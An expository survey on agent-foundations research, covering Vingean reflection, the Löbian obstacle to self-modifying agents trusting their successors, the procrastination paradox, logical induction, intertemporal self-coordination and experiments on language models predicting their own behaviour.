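Much of this work began at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). Its paper *MIRI Technical Research Agenda* points out that an agent can't foresee everything a smarter successor will do, because if it could, the successor wouldn't be smarter. In a 2013 paper on tiling agents, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff named this the Vingean principle, after the writer Vernor Vinge. Vingean reflection means reasoning about a successor, or one's own later self, within this limit.

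The encyclopedia entry *Vingean reflection* gives the example of Deep Blue, the chess computer that beat the world champion in 1997. Its programmers couldn't predict its moves, but they knew how it searched through possible continuations, so they had good reason to believe it was trying to win. An agent can likewise try to prove something about *every* action its successor might take, without knowing which one it will take.

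Backward induction, the usual way of planning ahead in game theory, violates the Vingean principle because it settles every later choice in advance. It first works out the best choice in every situation that could arise at the last step, then at the step before, and so on back to the present.

### The Löbian obstacle

Fallenstein and Soares (2014), in *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence*, study an agent with two parts, a suggester and a verifier. The suggester proposes actions. It may be clever, but the agent doesn't fully trust it, so each proposal must come with a formal proof that the action is at least as good as some default, such as doing nothing. If the verifier finds the proof valid, the agent takes the proposed action. Otherwise it takes the default. Anyone who believes that the proof system proves only truths can conclude that the agent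 never does worse than its default.

Now suppose the suggester proposes handing control to a successor of the same design, whose default is at least as good as the agent's own. The agent tries to prove that the handover is safe.

1. By reading the successor's code, it proves that the successor will either take its default or take an action that comes with a valid proof.
2. The default is good enough by assumption.
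3. If the successor takes some other action *a*, its system has proved that *a* is at least as good as the default. The agent still has to show that this is true. It needs the statement "if the successor's system proves this about *a*, then it is so".
4. The agent doesn't know which action the successor will take, so it needs this statement for every possible *a*.
5. If the successor uses the agent's own proof system, each of these statements has the form □P → P. By Löb's theorem, the system can prove □P → P only if it can prove P.
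6. So the agent can approve the successor this way only if it can already prove that every possible action is at least as good as the default. In other words, the default would have to be the worst thing the successor could do.

This is the Löbian obstacle. The agent's designers were able to approve it with the same argument because they believed its proof system was sound. The agent can't repeat their argument about a successor that uses the same system, and that includes itself a moment later. As *MIRI Technical Research Agenda* puts it, we would like an agent to be able to think "my own reasoning is sound, so its reasoning is sound as well".

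The obstacle also affects the Gödel machine, a design that Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed in 2003. The machine rewrites any part of its own code once it has proved that the rewrite is an improvement. Fallenstein and Soares point out that it can't prove that a new version with the same proof system would be sound. It also has trouble proving that any change is better than staying as it is, because it can't rule out that its present system is inconsistent, in which case it would accept any proposal and might by luck adopt the best one.

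### Successors with weaker proof systems

The simplest way to avoid this problem is to give each successor a weaker system than its predecessor. Let T₀ be ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory. Form T₁ by adding to T₀ the axioms that whatever T₀ proves is true, form T₂ from T₁ in the same way, and so on. An agent that uses T₇ can approve a successor that uses T₆, because T₇ contains the statements needed in step 3. That successor can approve one that uses T₅.

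After seven handovers the agent is down to T₀ and can't approve anything further. A higher starting number only delays this. Starting with a system that trusts all of T₀, T₁, T₂ and so on doesn't help either, because the first successor must use one particular system from the list, which leaves only finitely many handovers. The agent also uses up a level if it just keeps running without building a successor, since it has to approve its own later self in the same way. Successors are meant to be more capable, but each one has to be able to prove less than the one before.

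### The procrastination paradox

If the designer instead adds an axiom that whatever the agent's own system proves is true, the system becomes inconsistent, by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem. Fallenstein and Soares use an example that doesn't depend on formal logic to show what goes wrong.

An agent wants a button pressed and doesn't care when. At each moment it can press the button, or wait and face the same choice a moment later.

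1. Suppose I don't press the button now. A moment from now, my later self will either press it or leave it.
2. If it presses the button, I have what I want.
3. If it leaves the button, it must have found a good argument that the button will get pressed anyway. I trust its arguments, so the button will get pressed.
4. The button gets pressed in both cases, so I can safely leave it for now.

The agent does nothing. A moment later it is in the same situation, reasons the same way and does nothing again, so it never presses the button.

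Each self relies on the next one's argument, which relies in turn on the self after that. Programs A and B had the same problem when each waited for a simulation of the other. With a deadline, the last self would have to press the button, and the earlier selves would be right to rely on it. The paradox also disappears if the agent even slightly prefers an earlier press, because it can then never show that waiting is just as good.

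An agent that uses plain ZFC, with no trust in its own proofs, presses the button at once because it can't prove that waiting is safe. Fallenstein and Soares describe the Löbian obstacle as the way ZFC solves the paradox. An agent that starts with T₇ could put off pressing the button seven times, but its successor with T₀ would have to press it. A satisfactory repair has to let an agent trust its successors enough to hand over control indefinitely, without letting it pass on the same unfinished job forever.

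### Partial repairs

In 2013 Benja Fallenstein found an infinite sequence of sound proof systems in which each trusts the next, so the chain need not run out and an agent can justify any number of rewrites. This trust covers only statements that something holds at every time, such as "The AI never destroys the world", and a computation must be able to check each time separately. It doesn't cover "The button will eventually get pressed", because no finite period of waiting would prove that false, so an agent can't use this trust to put off pressing the button.

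*Vingean Reflection*, a summary of open problems from a MIRI workshop, reports that Marcello's Waterfall, a design built on an infinite chain of systems, escapes the Löbian obstacle but falls into the procrastination paradox. A modified version, the Consistency Waterfall, avoids both. But agents of either kind have to rewrite themselves at every step, because they trust the next system in the chain and not the one they are using.

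Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's "parametric polymorphism" lets an agent keep the same system. In a simplified version, the system includes a symbol *k* for an unspecified whole number and one extra axiom: if *k* is above 0 and the system proves a statement about *k*, then the statement is true of *k* − 1.

This axiom is safe. It is trivially true when *k* is 0, so everything the system proves is true for 0. That makes the axiom true when *k* is 1, so everything the system proves is true for 1 as well, and so on for each larger value.

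The agent acts only when it can prove that nothing will go wrong for the next *k* steps. To approve a later self that follows the same rule, it reasons like this:

1. My later self will act only on a proof that nothing will go wrong for *k* steps from then.
2. By the axiom, nothing will in fact go wrong for *k* − 1 steps from then.
3. I have checked that the present step is safe. That makes *k* steps from now.

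If *k* is 0, there is nothing to prove. Since *k* could be any number, the agent will be safe for as long as it runs. The agent never fully trusts its own proofs, because each one loses a step when another agent relies on it.

The same loss stops the agent from procrastinating. It can't rule out that *k* is 0, and if *k* is 0, the axiom doesn't apply to its later self's proofs, so it can't prove that waiting will get the button pressed.

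| Design | Can approve successors without limit | Avoids waiting forever | Can keep the same proof system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weaker and weaker systems | no | yes | no |
| Marcello's Waterfall | yes | no | no |
| Consistency Waterfall | yes | yes | no |
| Parametric polymorphism | yes | yes | yes |

The workshop summary *Vingean Reflection* describes a case that the last row can't handle. An agent facing a hard decision sees an exact copy of itself that has just worked through the same decision and chosen an action. Choosing the same action would save time. But the copy's proof covers *k* steps, so the agent can conclude only that the action is safe for *k* − 1, which is one too few. It can trust a copy only with decisions later than this one. The summary stipulates that the copy worked out the answer itself, because otherwise a whole series of copies could imitate one another without any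 of them doing the work.

An agent can also have trouble trusting its past selves. Suppose it runs out of memory and writes a theorem P in a notebook. When it reads the note a week later, it can infer that it once proved P, but Löb's theorem stops it from concluding that P is true. The mathematician Nik Weaver suggested that the agent should *act* on "I proved P", or "I proved that I proved P", just as it would act on P, without adding P to its beliefs. According to the workshop summary, this solves the notebook problem but not the original obstacle. *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013) proposes a more cautious solution, in which the second agent may prove theorems but may not act.

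Agents that all use the same system can sometimes trust one another by a Löbian argument, as two FairBots do, but this can depend on the order in which they look for proofs. In the blog post *a simple model of the loebstacle*, each agent in an endless line can quit or let the next one take over, and it would be best for all of them to continue. Each tries to prove statements of the form "if I do this, I get that much" in a fixed order. If every agent starts with the right statement about continuing, Löb's theorem makes it provable and they all continue. But if an agent first considers a provable statement about quitting, it quits. It can't show that continuing is safe, because an inconsistent successor might prove anything and do something disastrous.

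### Is proof the right model of trust?

According to the abstract in MIRI's *New report* (2015), real agents are unlikely to base their behaviour entirely on proofs, but proof is the best available formal model of abstract reasoning. *MIRI Technical Research Agenda* adds that people already use formal logic when they need very high reliability, for example in autopilot software. An agent about to replace itself with a smarter one would have at least as good a reason to use it.

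In the recent paper *A Rational Defense of Reasonable Reflection*, Amin defends the use of proofs and argues that progress in verification and language models makes self-modifying programs worth revisiting. If every modification must come with a proof, one can prove properties of the whole system even as its code changes. Löb's theorem doesn't prevent this if modifications can't change the proof checker and the people running the system trust the checker, because the agent then doesn't need to prove that its own system is sound.

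Even if an agent proves that its successor will do better on a measured objective, the successor may do worse on the real one. *The Self-Improvement Problem* (2026) includes a result in which a system's true score falls, although its goals never change, because its measured objective is only a stand-in for the real one.

An agent could also trust its successor without a proof that the successor is sound. It could have a rule to act on whatever the successor proves, as it acts on its own proofs, and this would work well if the successor is in fact sound. I don't think this solves the problem, because the trust then comes from the designer, and an agent that can edit its own code still has to decide whether to keep the rule.

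A third objection is that Löb's theorem concerns proof, while real agents have degrees of belief. Stuart Armstrong observed in 2013 that the theorem fails for probabilistic reasoning. *Formalizing the presumption of independence* (2022) suggests that a system that makes reasoned estimates, and revises them as it encounters new arguments, could plausibly trust itself. If it learned that there is a good argument that some number is large, it would then raise its estimate of that number before seeing the argument. But nobody has yet built such an estimator, and Fallenstein showed that an early probabilistic system, designed to avoid the obstacle, was open to almost the same procrastination paradox.

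The obstacle also arises outside mathematical proof. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) shows that it affects any notion of knowledge or belief that meets the three conditions used to prove Löb's theorem, once the agent can form sentences about its own beliefs. Most standard logics of knowledge and belief meet these conditions and also build in trust in one's own beliefs, so they become inconsistent. The paper offers two weaker logics that avoid this inconsistency.

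*Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) drops the goal of certifying a successor completely and requires only approximate trust over a limited period. This is probably closer to what an engineer would accept, but it doesn't settle what happens when the period ends and the successor has to approve its own successor.

### Agents with no wish to change themselves

*Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) defines trust without mentioning proof. One agent trusts another if, given the chance, it wouldn't prefer to modify that agent. An agent tiles if its earlier selves trust its later ones.

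Many agents fail this test even though their goals never change. Suppose that a perfect predictor will toss a fair coin. If it lands heads, the predictor asks the agent for 10 dollars. If it lands tails, the predictor pays the agent 100 dollars, but only if the agent would have paid on heads. Before the toss, an agent that would pay can expect to gain ½ × 100 − ½ × 10 = 45 dollars. Once the coin has landed heads, paying only loses the agent 10 dollars, so an agent that follows either causal or evidential decision theory will refuse. Before the toss, such an agent would therefore like to bind its later self to pay.

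The twin Prisoner's Dilemma produces the same conflict in a causal decision theorist. Suppose it knows someone will copy it tomorrow and make the two copies play each other. Rewriting itself today would cause both copies to cooperate, so causal decision theory recommends the rewrite. Tomorrow, the same theory would recommend defecting.

Under updateless decision theory, which Wei Dai proposed in 2009, an agent does whatever it would have wanted to commit to before it learned anything about its situation. Such an agent pays the 10 dollars without having to bind itself. Demski and colleagues prove that it never strictly prefers to modify itself if it chooses its whole policy at once and its reward depends only on its outward behaviour. Its policy could already include anything the modified agent would do, so it gains nothing from the modification.

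They find this result unsatisfying because it ignores the Vingean principle. An agent that has chosen its response to every possible observation leaves its later selves nothing to work out. In Dai's first version of the theory, the agent chooses one response at a time, which is more realistic, but it can fail to coordinate with itself. Suppose an agent must twice choose between pressing a red button and a green one. It gets $10 for pressing green both times, $5 for pressing red both times, and nothing otherwise. Between the two choices, someone erases its memory of the first and tells it that it is on its second try.

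If an agent thinks its other self will press green with probability *g*, its expected payoff is 10*g* dollars for green and 5(1 − *g*) dollars for red. Green is better only if *g* is above one third. An agent that thinks *g* is one quarter expects 2.50 dollars from green and 3.75 from red, so it presses red. If it reasons this way both times, it gets 5 dollars instead of 10, and each self would have liked to rewire the other.

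Demski and colleagues prove that the one-at-a-time agent also tiles, but they have to assume that it faces no coordination problems of this kind. The agent must know that its later self will follow the same decision rule, but not what that self will choose. It must still estimate the value of that choice as accurately as if it knew the choice. They compare this to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know what it is, and admit that this requirement almost violates the Vingean principle. The theorem also covers only self-modifications that change a single response.

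### Successive selves as players

Economists treated a person's successive selves as separate players long before researchers began to worry about self-modifying machines. In 1955 Robert Strotz found that people reliably carry out their own plans only if they discount the future exponentially, so that each further day of delay reduces a reward's value by the same proportion. People and animals tend to discount the near future much more steeply than this, so they change their minds as a reward or cost gets close. The psychiatrist George Ainslie describes procrastination as the most basic case of such a temporary preference.

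Suppose that someone has to do a chore on one of four days, and its unpleasantness is 4 on the first day, 6 on the second, 9 on the third and 20 on the fourth. Each day, they count unpleasantness on any later day at half its value.

A naive person assumes that their later selves will follow today's plan. On day one, a chore takes 4 units of effort and tomorrow's 6 feels like 3, so they plan to do it tomorrow. On day two, it takes 6 and the next day's 9 feels like 4.5, so they put it off again. On day three, it takes 9 and the next day's 20 feels like 10, so they finally do it.

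A sophisticated person predicts that on day two they would leave the chore until day three. Their choice on day one is therefore between 4 now and 9 later, which feels like 4.5, so they do the chore at once. As with the button, an agent delays when it trusts its later selves and gets the job done when it doesn't.

Strotz described two ways of dealing with unreliable later selves. One is to bind them, for example with an alarm clock that is hard to turn off. The other is to choose the best plan that they will actually follow, as the sophisticated person does.

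Distrust can also be the whole problem. Take a man who works late every night because he doesn't believe he would work hard tomorrow even if he got a good night's sleep. All his selves want the same thing, and they can still get stuck. Suppose that an agent chooses every day among three options worth 2, 1 and 0 points, and discounts the next day's points by a factor of 0.9. Its selves follow this pattern:

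- Choose the option worth 1, as long as every earlier self has done so.
- If any earlier self has ever done anything else, choose the option worth 0 forever.

A self that keeps to the pattern can expect 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10 points. One that takes the 2 points gets nothing afterwards. So each self does best to choose 1 point, and each correctly predicts what the others will do. The pattern is therefore a Nash equilibrium among the selves, although they would get 20 points if they chose the best option every day.

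This equilibrium depends on a threat that the later selves have no reason to carry out, because if one self took the 2 points, the next would gain nothing by punishing everyone, including itself. Game theorists rule out such threats by requiring each choice to be the best one after any history, even one that never occurs. Let *m* be the least that any self can expect under this stricter rule. A self can always take 2 points now and leave at least *m* to the next one, so *m* is at least 2 + 0.9*m*, and therefore at least 20. That is also the most any self could get, so every self takes the 2 points.

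The stricter rule helps the agent only because each self can see what the earlier ones did. It doesn't help the agent with the red and green buttons, whose second self doesn't remember the first choice. If each self expects the other to press red, pressing red is the better choice.

It may also be too strict for people, who sometimes punish themselves for breaking a rule. They also seldom work out what their later selves will believe about one another. A recovering alcoholic may turn down a drink because being sober has become part of who she is, without calculating how one drink would change her predictions about next week. If an agent can rely on every later self to respect a self-image, it might be able to coordinate with itself without that regress of predictions, though this is still a conjecture. The self-image could also keep an agent stuck, for example if the man who works late has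 come to think of himself as someone who always does.

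## Logical induction: learning what one will later believe

An agent that relies only on proofs has no opinion about a statement until it proves or disproves it. It might more easily trust its later self if it had degrees of belief in mathematical statements and revised them as it thought. Ordinary probability theory doesn't allow for this. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) gives the example of the claim that the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7. If the claim is true, it follows from arithmetic just as 1 + 1 = 2 does, and the laws of probability then require anyone certain that 1 + 1 = 2 to be certain of the digit too. A perfectly coherent program would already be certain of the output of every program that halts, including its own.

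Someone who hasn't worked out the digit should instead give 7 a probability of about one in ten. Garrabrant and colleagues wanted a rule that a program could follow to assign such probabilities, including to statements about its own present and future probabilities. They solved this by treating the program's beliefs as prices in a market.

### Beliefs as prices

A share in a statement pays 1 dollar if the statement is true and nothing if it is false. If the reasoner gives the statement a probability of 0.7, anyone can buy or sell shares in it at 70 cents. The reasoner sets new prices every day. A theorem prover slowly works through longer and longer proofs, and by day *n* it has released every theorem of Peano arithmetic with a proof of at most *n* characters. The reasoner should have sensible prices for statements that the prover won't reach for a very long time.

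Traders are simple programs that try to profit from mistakes in the prices. On each day n, a trader produces a strategy, which determines how many shares it will buy or sell at any prices the market might set. A trader is efficiently computable if the time it takes to produce its strategy grows no faster than some fixed power of n, such as n² or n³.

To measure a trader's success, we need a value for shares in statements that the prover hasn't settled. Garrabrant and colleagues consider every way of labelling statements true or false that is consistent with what the prover has released so far, and value the trader's shares under each. A trader exploits the market if its net worth, over all days and all these labellings, has no upper limit but never falls below some fixed level. The logical induction criterion is that no efficiently computable trader exploits the market. A logical inductor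 is a reasoner that meets this criterion.

Suppose the price of 1 + 1 = 2 stays at 50 cents forever, and a trader buys one share a day. If the prover releases the theorem on day 10, the trader has risked at most $4.50 before then. Every share gains 50 cents, so the trader's profit grows without limit and the trader exploits the market.

A trader can also profit without finding out whether a statement is true. If a price kept swinging between 40 and 60 cents, a trader could buy a share at 40 and sell it at 60, gaining 20 cents each time and ending up with no shares. No trader can do this forever against a logical inductor, so the price of every statement must eventually settle. This trader bets only on the market's later prices, which are the reasoner's later beliefs. Bets like these help set the prices, so the reasoner is partly made of programs that predict it.

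The criterion also requires the reasoner to learn patterns before it can check them. Suppose an efficient program can write out the code of an endless series of opponents. All of them cooperate, but each takes far longer to run than the last. If the price of "opponent *n* cooperates" kept falling below 90 cents on day *n*, a trader could buy a share, wait for the prover to confirm the statement, make more than 10 cents, and repeat. So the price on day *n* must approach 1 dollar, long before anyone could finish running opponent *n*. Garrabrant and colleagues compare the reasoner to the mathematician G. H. Hardy, who comes to trust Srinivasa Ramanujan's unproved claims after verifying enough of them.

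Levine suggests that such prices could help an agent facing an unfamiliar program. FairBot either finds or fails to find a proof that its opponent cooperates, but a logical inductor can assign a probability to the opponent's cooperation while the search for a proof continues.

### Setting a day's prices

The prices depend on the trades, but the trades also depend on the prices. Garrabrant and colleagues resolve this with a fixed point, as in the proof that reflective oracles exist, but here an ordinary program can find a good enough approximation. It works like this:

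1. The program lists all efficiently computable traders, and trader *k* joins the market on day *k*. Each trader comes in many versions, with budgets of 1 dollar, 2 dollars, 3 dollars and so on. Each version scales down any trade that could make it lose more than its budget.
2. The program adds up all the versions' trades to form one combined trader. Trader *k* with budget *b* has a weight of 1/2ᵏ⁺ᵇ, so later traders and larger budgets count for less.
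3. Take any list of prices for the day. Raise the price of each statement that the combined trader would buy at those prices, and lower the price of each one that it would sell, keeping every price between 0 and 1. If the trades vary continuously with the prices, so does this adjustment, and Brouwer's theorem guarantees that some list of prices stays the same.
4. At those prices, the combined trader buys only shares that cost a full dollar and sells only shares that cost nothing. Neither kind of trade can make a profit, whatever turns out to be true.
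5. The program searches through lists of fractions until it finds prices close enough to the fixed point that the combined trader can gain at most 1/2ⁿ dollars on day *n*. Its total gain over all days is then less than ½ + ¼ + ⅛ + …, or 1 dollar.

Suppose that some trader exploited the market. One of its versions would have a large enough budget to do the same, and the combined trader would receive a fixed share of that version's unlimited profit. The other versions' weighted losses could never total more than 2 dollars, so the combined trader's profit would also be unlimited. But the combined trader can't make more than 1 dollar, so no trader exploits the market.

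The budgets shift influence towards successful traders. A version that has lost most of its money can make only small trades, which hardly affect the prices, while one that has made money can make larger ones. Whenever a price is between 0 and 1, purchases and sales within the combined trader almost cancel out, so some traders gain roughly what others lose.

Many prediction methods combine the advice of several experts, each of which predicts the world. The traders can be much simpler. For example, one trader might only compare the price of each statement with the price of its double negation, then buy the cheaper one and sell the more expensive one, without knowing what either means. Garrabrant and colleagues think their method works partly because each trader can correct one flaw in the reasoner's beliefs without having a complete model of the world.

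### A sentence about its own price

The trick that lets a program contain its own text also lets us write a sentence χ that means "today's price of χ is below 50 cents".

If the price is 40 cents, χ is true, and anyone who buys a share gains 60 cents. If the price is 60 cents, χ is false, and anyone who sells a share gains 60 cents. If a trader could buy one share at any price below 50 cents and sell one at any price from 50 cents up, no price would balance the market, because the trader would push any price below 50 cents up and any other price down.

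This is why trades must vary continuously with prices. A trader may buy one share at 49 cents or less and sell one at 51 cents or more, but the amount it trades must change gradually between those prices. If the amount changes at a steady rate, the trader trades nothing at 50 cents, and that price balances the market.

At exactly 50 cents, however, χ is false, because the price isn't *below* 50 cents. A second trader still can't count on profiting by selling at that price, because a continuous strategy that sells at 50 cents also sells at slightly lower prices. Suppose the second trader sells a fifth of a share at any price near 50 cents. The first trader buys a fifth of a share at 49.8 cents, so the market now balances there. That makes χ true, and the second trader loses about 10 cents to the first.

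Garrabrant and colleagues consider a sequence of these sentences, one for each day, and prove that each sentence's price on its own day converges to 50 cents. If the sentences say "below 80 cents" instead, the price converges to 80 cents, and the proportion of true sentences so far keeps coming back close to 80 per cent. Whether a given day's sentence is true depends on tiny differences in the price that no trader can reliably exploit.

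There is no contradiction, because each day's sentence is either true or false, and anyone with enough computing time can find out which by recalculating that day's price. A price of 49.99 cents makes χ true, but the reasoner is only unsure of χ and hasn't denied it. The diagonal argument works by reversing a definite answer, which the reasoner doesn't give. Reflective oracles avoid the same contradiction by answering at random, but a deterministic program can compute a logical inductor's prices.

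Garrabrant and colleagues illustrate this with a friend who has a very precise brain scanner. The friend asks how likely you think this claim is: "At 10 o'clock tomorrow, you will give this claim a probability below 80 per cent." If you become confident that the claim is true, your probability is too high for it to be true. If you become confident that it is false, your probability is low enough to make it true. You end up so close to 80 per cent that you can't tell whether the scanner will show your probability to be below it.

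### Knowing and trusting its own beliefs

Write Pₙ(φ) for the price of φ on day *n*, and take any sequence of statements φ₁, φ₂, … that an efficient program can write out. The introspection theorem shows that the reasoner learns what its own prices are. For any two bounds *a* and *b*, there are margins δₙ and errors εₙ, both shrinking to zero, such that

- if Pₙ(φₙ) lies between *a* and *b*, and more than δₙ from both, then Pₙ("a < Pₙ(φₙ) < b") > 1 − εₙ;
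- if Pₙ(φₙ) lies outside that range by more than δₙ, then Pₙ("a < Pₙ(φₙ) < b") < εₙ.

So if the reasoner gives φₙ a probability of 0.7, it eventually becomes almost certain that this probability is between 0.6 and 0.8. It learns this without running a copy of itself, because the statement about the price of φₙ is another stock in the same market, and a trader that sees the price of φₙ can bet on that statement. The theorem still allows the reasoner to be unsure when a price is extremely close to a bound, as the price of χ is.

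The reasoner also learns to predict its later beliefs. If Eₙ stands for an expected value calculated from the prices on day *n*, and f(n) is some later day, then in the long run

Pₙ(φₙ) ≈ Eₙ("P_f(n)(φₙ)").

Today's probability is therefore close to the average of the probabilities the reasoner expects to have later. Suppose it thinks a price is equally likely to be 90 or 30 cents later. Today's price should then be about 60 cents. If it were 50, traders could profit on average by buying now and selling later. The later day can be as distant as day 2ⁿ, when the reasoner will have had far more time to think. Like an agent that follows the Vingean principle, the reasoner can expect its later self to know better without knowing what that self will conclude.

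The self-trust theorem concerns what the reasoner believes on the supposition that it will later be confident. Roughly, it is

Pₙ(φₙ | P_f(n)(φₙ) > p) ≳ p,

where the bar means "given that" and ≳ means that any shortfall shrinks to zero. For example, the reasoner may now think that φₙ is unlikely. But if it supposes that it will later think φₙ more than 95 per cent likely, then on that supposition it already gives φₙ a probability of at least about 95 per cent.

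By Löb's theorem, a proof system can prove "if I can prove P, then P" only for statements P that it can prove. A logical inductor's self-trust also covers statements that it thinks are false. This is possible because it learns from experience and doesn't have to prove that its reasoning is sound. The trust is only approximate, and it has an exception. Let φₙ be the sentence "on day f(n), I will give this sentence a probability below 0.5". Given that the later probability will be 0.5 or more, φₙ is false by definition, so the inductor should now give it a probability near 0, despite the higher later probability.

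The exact theorem allows for this by replacing the sharp threshold with a gradual one. Let S be 0 if the later price is *p* or less, and let it rise steadily to 1 as the price rises slightly above *p*. Let 1(φₙ) be 1 if φₙ is true and 0 if it is false. Then

Eₙ("1(φₙ) × S") ≳ p × Eₙ("S").

This makes little difference for most statements, but in the exceptional case it lets the reasoner disagree with its later self about which side of 0.5 the price will fall on.

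Löb's theorem still applies to the inductor. If its prover can't prove P, then it can't prove □P → P either, and the inductor's price for any sentence its prover can't prove settles below 1. Its price for "arithmetic is consistent" settles somewhere between 0 and 1. But the inductor does become almost certain that arithmetic has no contradiction with a proof of at most f(n) characters, for any computable function f, however fast it grows.

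This partly overcomes the Löbian obstacle, since the reasoner trusts a later self that it can't fully predict. But the theorem concerns the beliefs of one reasoner that keeps running the same program. An agent that hands control to a successor also has to trust the successor's goals, and the successor may have a different design.

### Results that hold only in the long run

The theorems guarantee nothing about any particular day. If we set every price to zero on day 23 and changed nothing else, the reasoner would still be a logical inductor, because traders can make only a limited profit from one day's mistakes.

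No program can calculate how long we have to wait for accurate prices either. Suppose that one could calculate, for any statement and any margin, a day after which the statement's price would stay within that margin of 1 dollar if it were a theorem. We could use it to decide whether any given statement is a theorem:

1. Search for a proof of the statement. If it is a theorem, we eventually find one.
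2. At the same time, look for a margin and a day for which the price is still too low after the deadline. If the statement isn't a theorem, its price settles below 1, so we eventually find such a case.

One of the searches must succeed. But no program can decide in general which statements are theorems of arithmetic, so the deadlines can't be computable.

The construction is also far too slow to use, since it searches for each day's prices by brute force. Garrabrant and colleagues call it "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical". It can't devote extra computation to chosen questions, such as a particular conjecture. Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues add in *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017) that the way it updates its beliefs is not very transparent. Garrabrant and colleagues had suggested in 2016 that a version with a small set of fast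 traders might work well in a limited domain. Levine's 2026 survey still presents the criterion in its original form.

### Actions that the agent never takes

The market corrects a false belief only if a trader can profit by betting against it. Garrabrant explains in *Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory* (2017) that this causes problems when the belief is about an action the agent doesn't take. In his example, a version of the five-and-ten problem, an agent chooses between a five-dollar bill and a ten-dollar bill every day. It takes the five if its inductor's expected payoff is higher given that it takes the five than given that it takes the ten. Otherwise, it takes the ten.

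Suppose one trader starts with a large budget and bets that if the agent takes the ten, it will get nothing. This conditional bet is void if the agent takes the five. A trader can make it with ordinary shares, by buying shares in "the agent takes the ten and gets nothing" and selling enough shares in "the agent takes the ten" to cover the cost. If the agent takes the five, both kinds of share are worthless and the trader loses nothing.

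The trader's bets make the ten look worthless, so the agent takes the five and the bets are void. The trader still has all its money the next day and can make the same bets again. Traders that value the ten correctly can't profit, because their conditional bets are void too. The agent can therefore take the five forever even though its beliefs satisfy the logical induction criterion.

In effect, one part of the agent controls what the whole agent does by making a prediction that the agent never tests. If the agent sometimes took the ten as an experiment, the trader would lose money each time and eventually run out. But experiments have the drawbacks described earlier, and other agents may foresee them. In a comment on Garrabrant's post, cousin_it points out that agents with a halting oracle, which can tell whether any program halts, don't need to experiment. He suggests that the problem may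 come from approximating ideal reasoning rather than from the ideal itself.

### Logical inductors that predict each other

*Logical Time*, a post on the AI Alignment Forum, describes how agents of this kind can learn to predict each other from what similar agents do in similar situations, without simulating each other. If an agent settles into a reliable pattern, even an inductor that has run for much less time can learn to forecast it.

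Another post, *logical inductors converge to correlated equilibria kinda*, shows that when such agents play the same game repeatedly, their long-run behaviour can approach a correlated equilibrium of the single-round game. In a correlated equilibrium, no player can gain by departing from the move a shared signal assigns to it. The result assumes that each agent's forecast of the others doesn't depend on which move it considers making itself.

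The assumption fails if one agent is much more powerful. Suppose two agents play matching pennies, and the stronger one, which wins if their choices match, can simulate the weaker one's choice except on rare days when the weaker one experiments. A win is worth 1, and the weaker agent also gets 0.01 if both play heads. In equilibrium, the weaker agent would randomise and get about ½ on average. But it learns that the stronger agent will nearly always match whatever it plays, so it settles on heads, which earns it 0.01.

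Even well-matched inductors may settle into an arbitrary pattern. In the game of Chicken, two drivers head towards each other, and each can swerve or go straight. Suppose one inductor has a rich trader that makes swerving look bad on even-numbered days, and the other has one that does the same on odd-numbered days. Each driver learns to swerve when the other will go straight. The pattern may continue after both traders have run out of money, because a driver who goes straight on the wrong day crashes. The post gives an informal argument for this but no proof.

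In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the only correlated equilibrium is mutual defection. But the result doesn't apply to exact twins, because each twin's forecast of the other depends on its own move. If the twins choose by evidential reasoning and always experiment on the same days and in the same way, they can learn to cooperate. If they experiment independently, they learn to defect, as described earlier. If they never experiment and always defect, they may never learn what would happen if they cooperated.

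*Logical Time* also criticizes these agents for considering only the payoff from their current decision and ignoring that other agents will learn from it. As a result, they can do worse even in that decision.

*A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (2023) applies a similar idea directly to choices. Its agents consider hypotheses that each recommend an action and promise a reward. They keep testing these hypotheses and follow the ones that deliver the promised reward. Two such agents can learn to cooperate in the Prisoner's Dilemma, although each treats every round as a separate decision. Cooperation lasts only if any hypothesis that promises more than 2 points for defecting fails its tests, which, with the usual payoffs, requires the other agent to defect in at least about half of them. The theory doesn't guarantee this. Each agent is guaranteed to average at least 1 point in the long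 run, but some pairs settle on full cooperation and others on outcomes barely better than mutual defection.

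## Language models that predict themselves and meet their copies

A large language model writes text by repeatedly predicting the next token (a word or part of a word). When it works as an agent, the text includes both its observations and its own actions, so it predicts both in the same way. In *A game theory for foundation models shows new paths to rational cooperation*, Meulemans, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026) model these systems as embedded agents, which predict a world that includes themselves. Researchers can test whether this description fits by measuring how well a language model predicts its own behaviour and checking whether it treats a copy of itself differently from a stranger.

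### Predicting oneself better than an outsider can

A correct forecast doesn't show that a model has a self-model. It can predict that it would answer "36" to 9 × 4 simply because almost any model would. Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024), in *Looking Inward*, therefore compared each model with an outsider that had the same evidence:

1. They gave model A many prompts, such as a list of animals to continue, and recorded some property of each answer, such as its second letter.
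2. They trained A on 30,000 questions about what such properties of its answers would be.
3. They trained model B on the same number and mix of questions about A.
4. They asked both models about A's answers to new kinds of prompt.

The models had to reply without writing out any reasoning. The questions were about properties of a model's answer, because a model asked to predict its whole answer could ignore the question and just respond to the prompt.

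| Model predicted | Accuracy when predicting itself | Accuracy of the outsider |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 48.5% | 31.8% (GPT-4o) |
| GPT-4o | 49.4% | 36.6% (Llama 3.1 70B) |

GPT-4o was more capable than Llama, but it predicted Llama less accurately than Llama predicted itself. Before the training, GPT-4o had predicted itself correctly only 32.6 per cent of the time, little better than always guessing the most common answer. The older GPT-3.5 predicted itself just 0.8 percentage points better than other models did.

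Two further results are hard to explain by what the models learned in training. Llama was trained to predict only its most likely answers, yet it also became better at forecasting how often it would give less likely ones. In one test, its average error fell from 23 points to 8.7, while the outsider's was 21.3. Binder and colleagues also trained GPT-4o on 1,000 answers from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which changed how GPT-4o responded to other prompts too. They gave it no new questions about itself, yet on prompts where its behaviour had changed, its forecasts matched the new behaviour 35.4 per cent of the time and the old behaviour 21.7 per cent.

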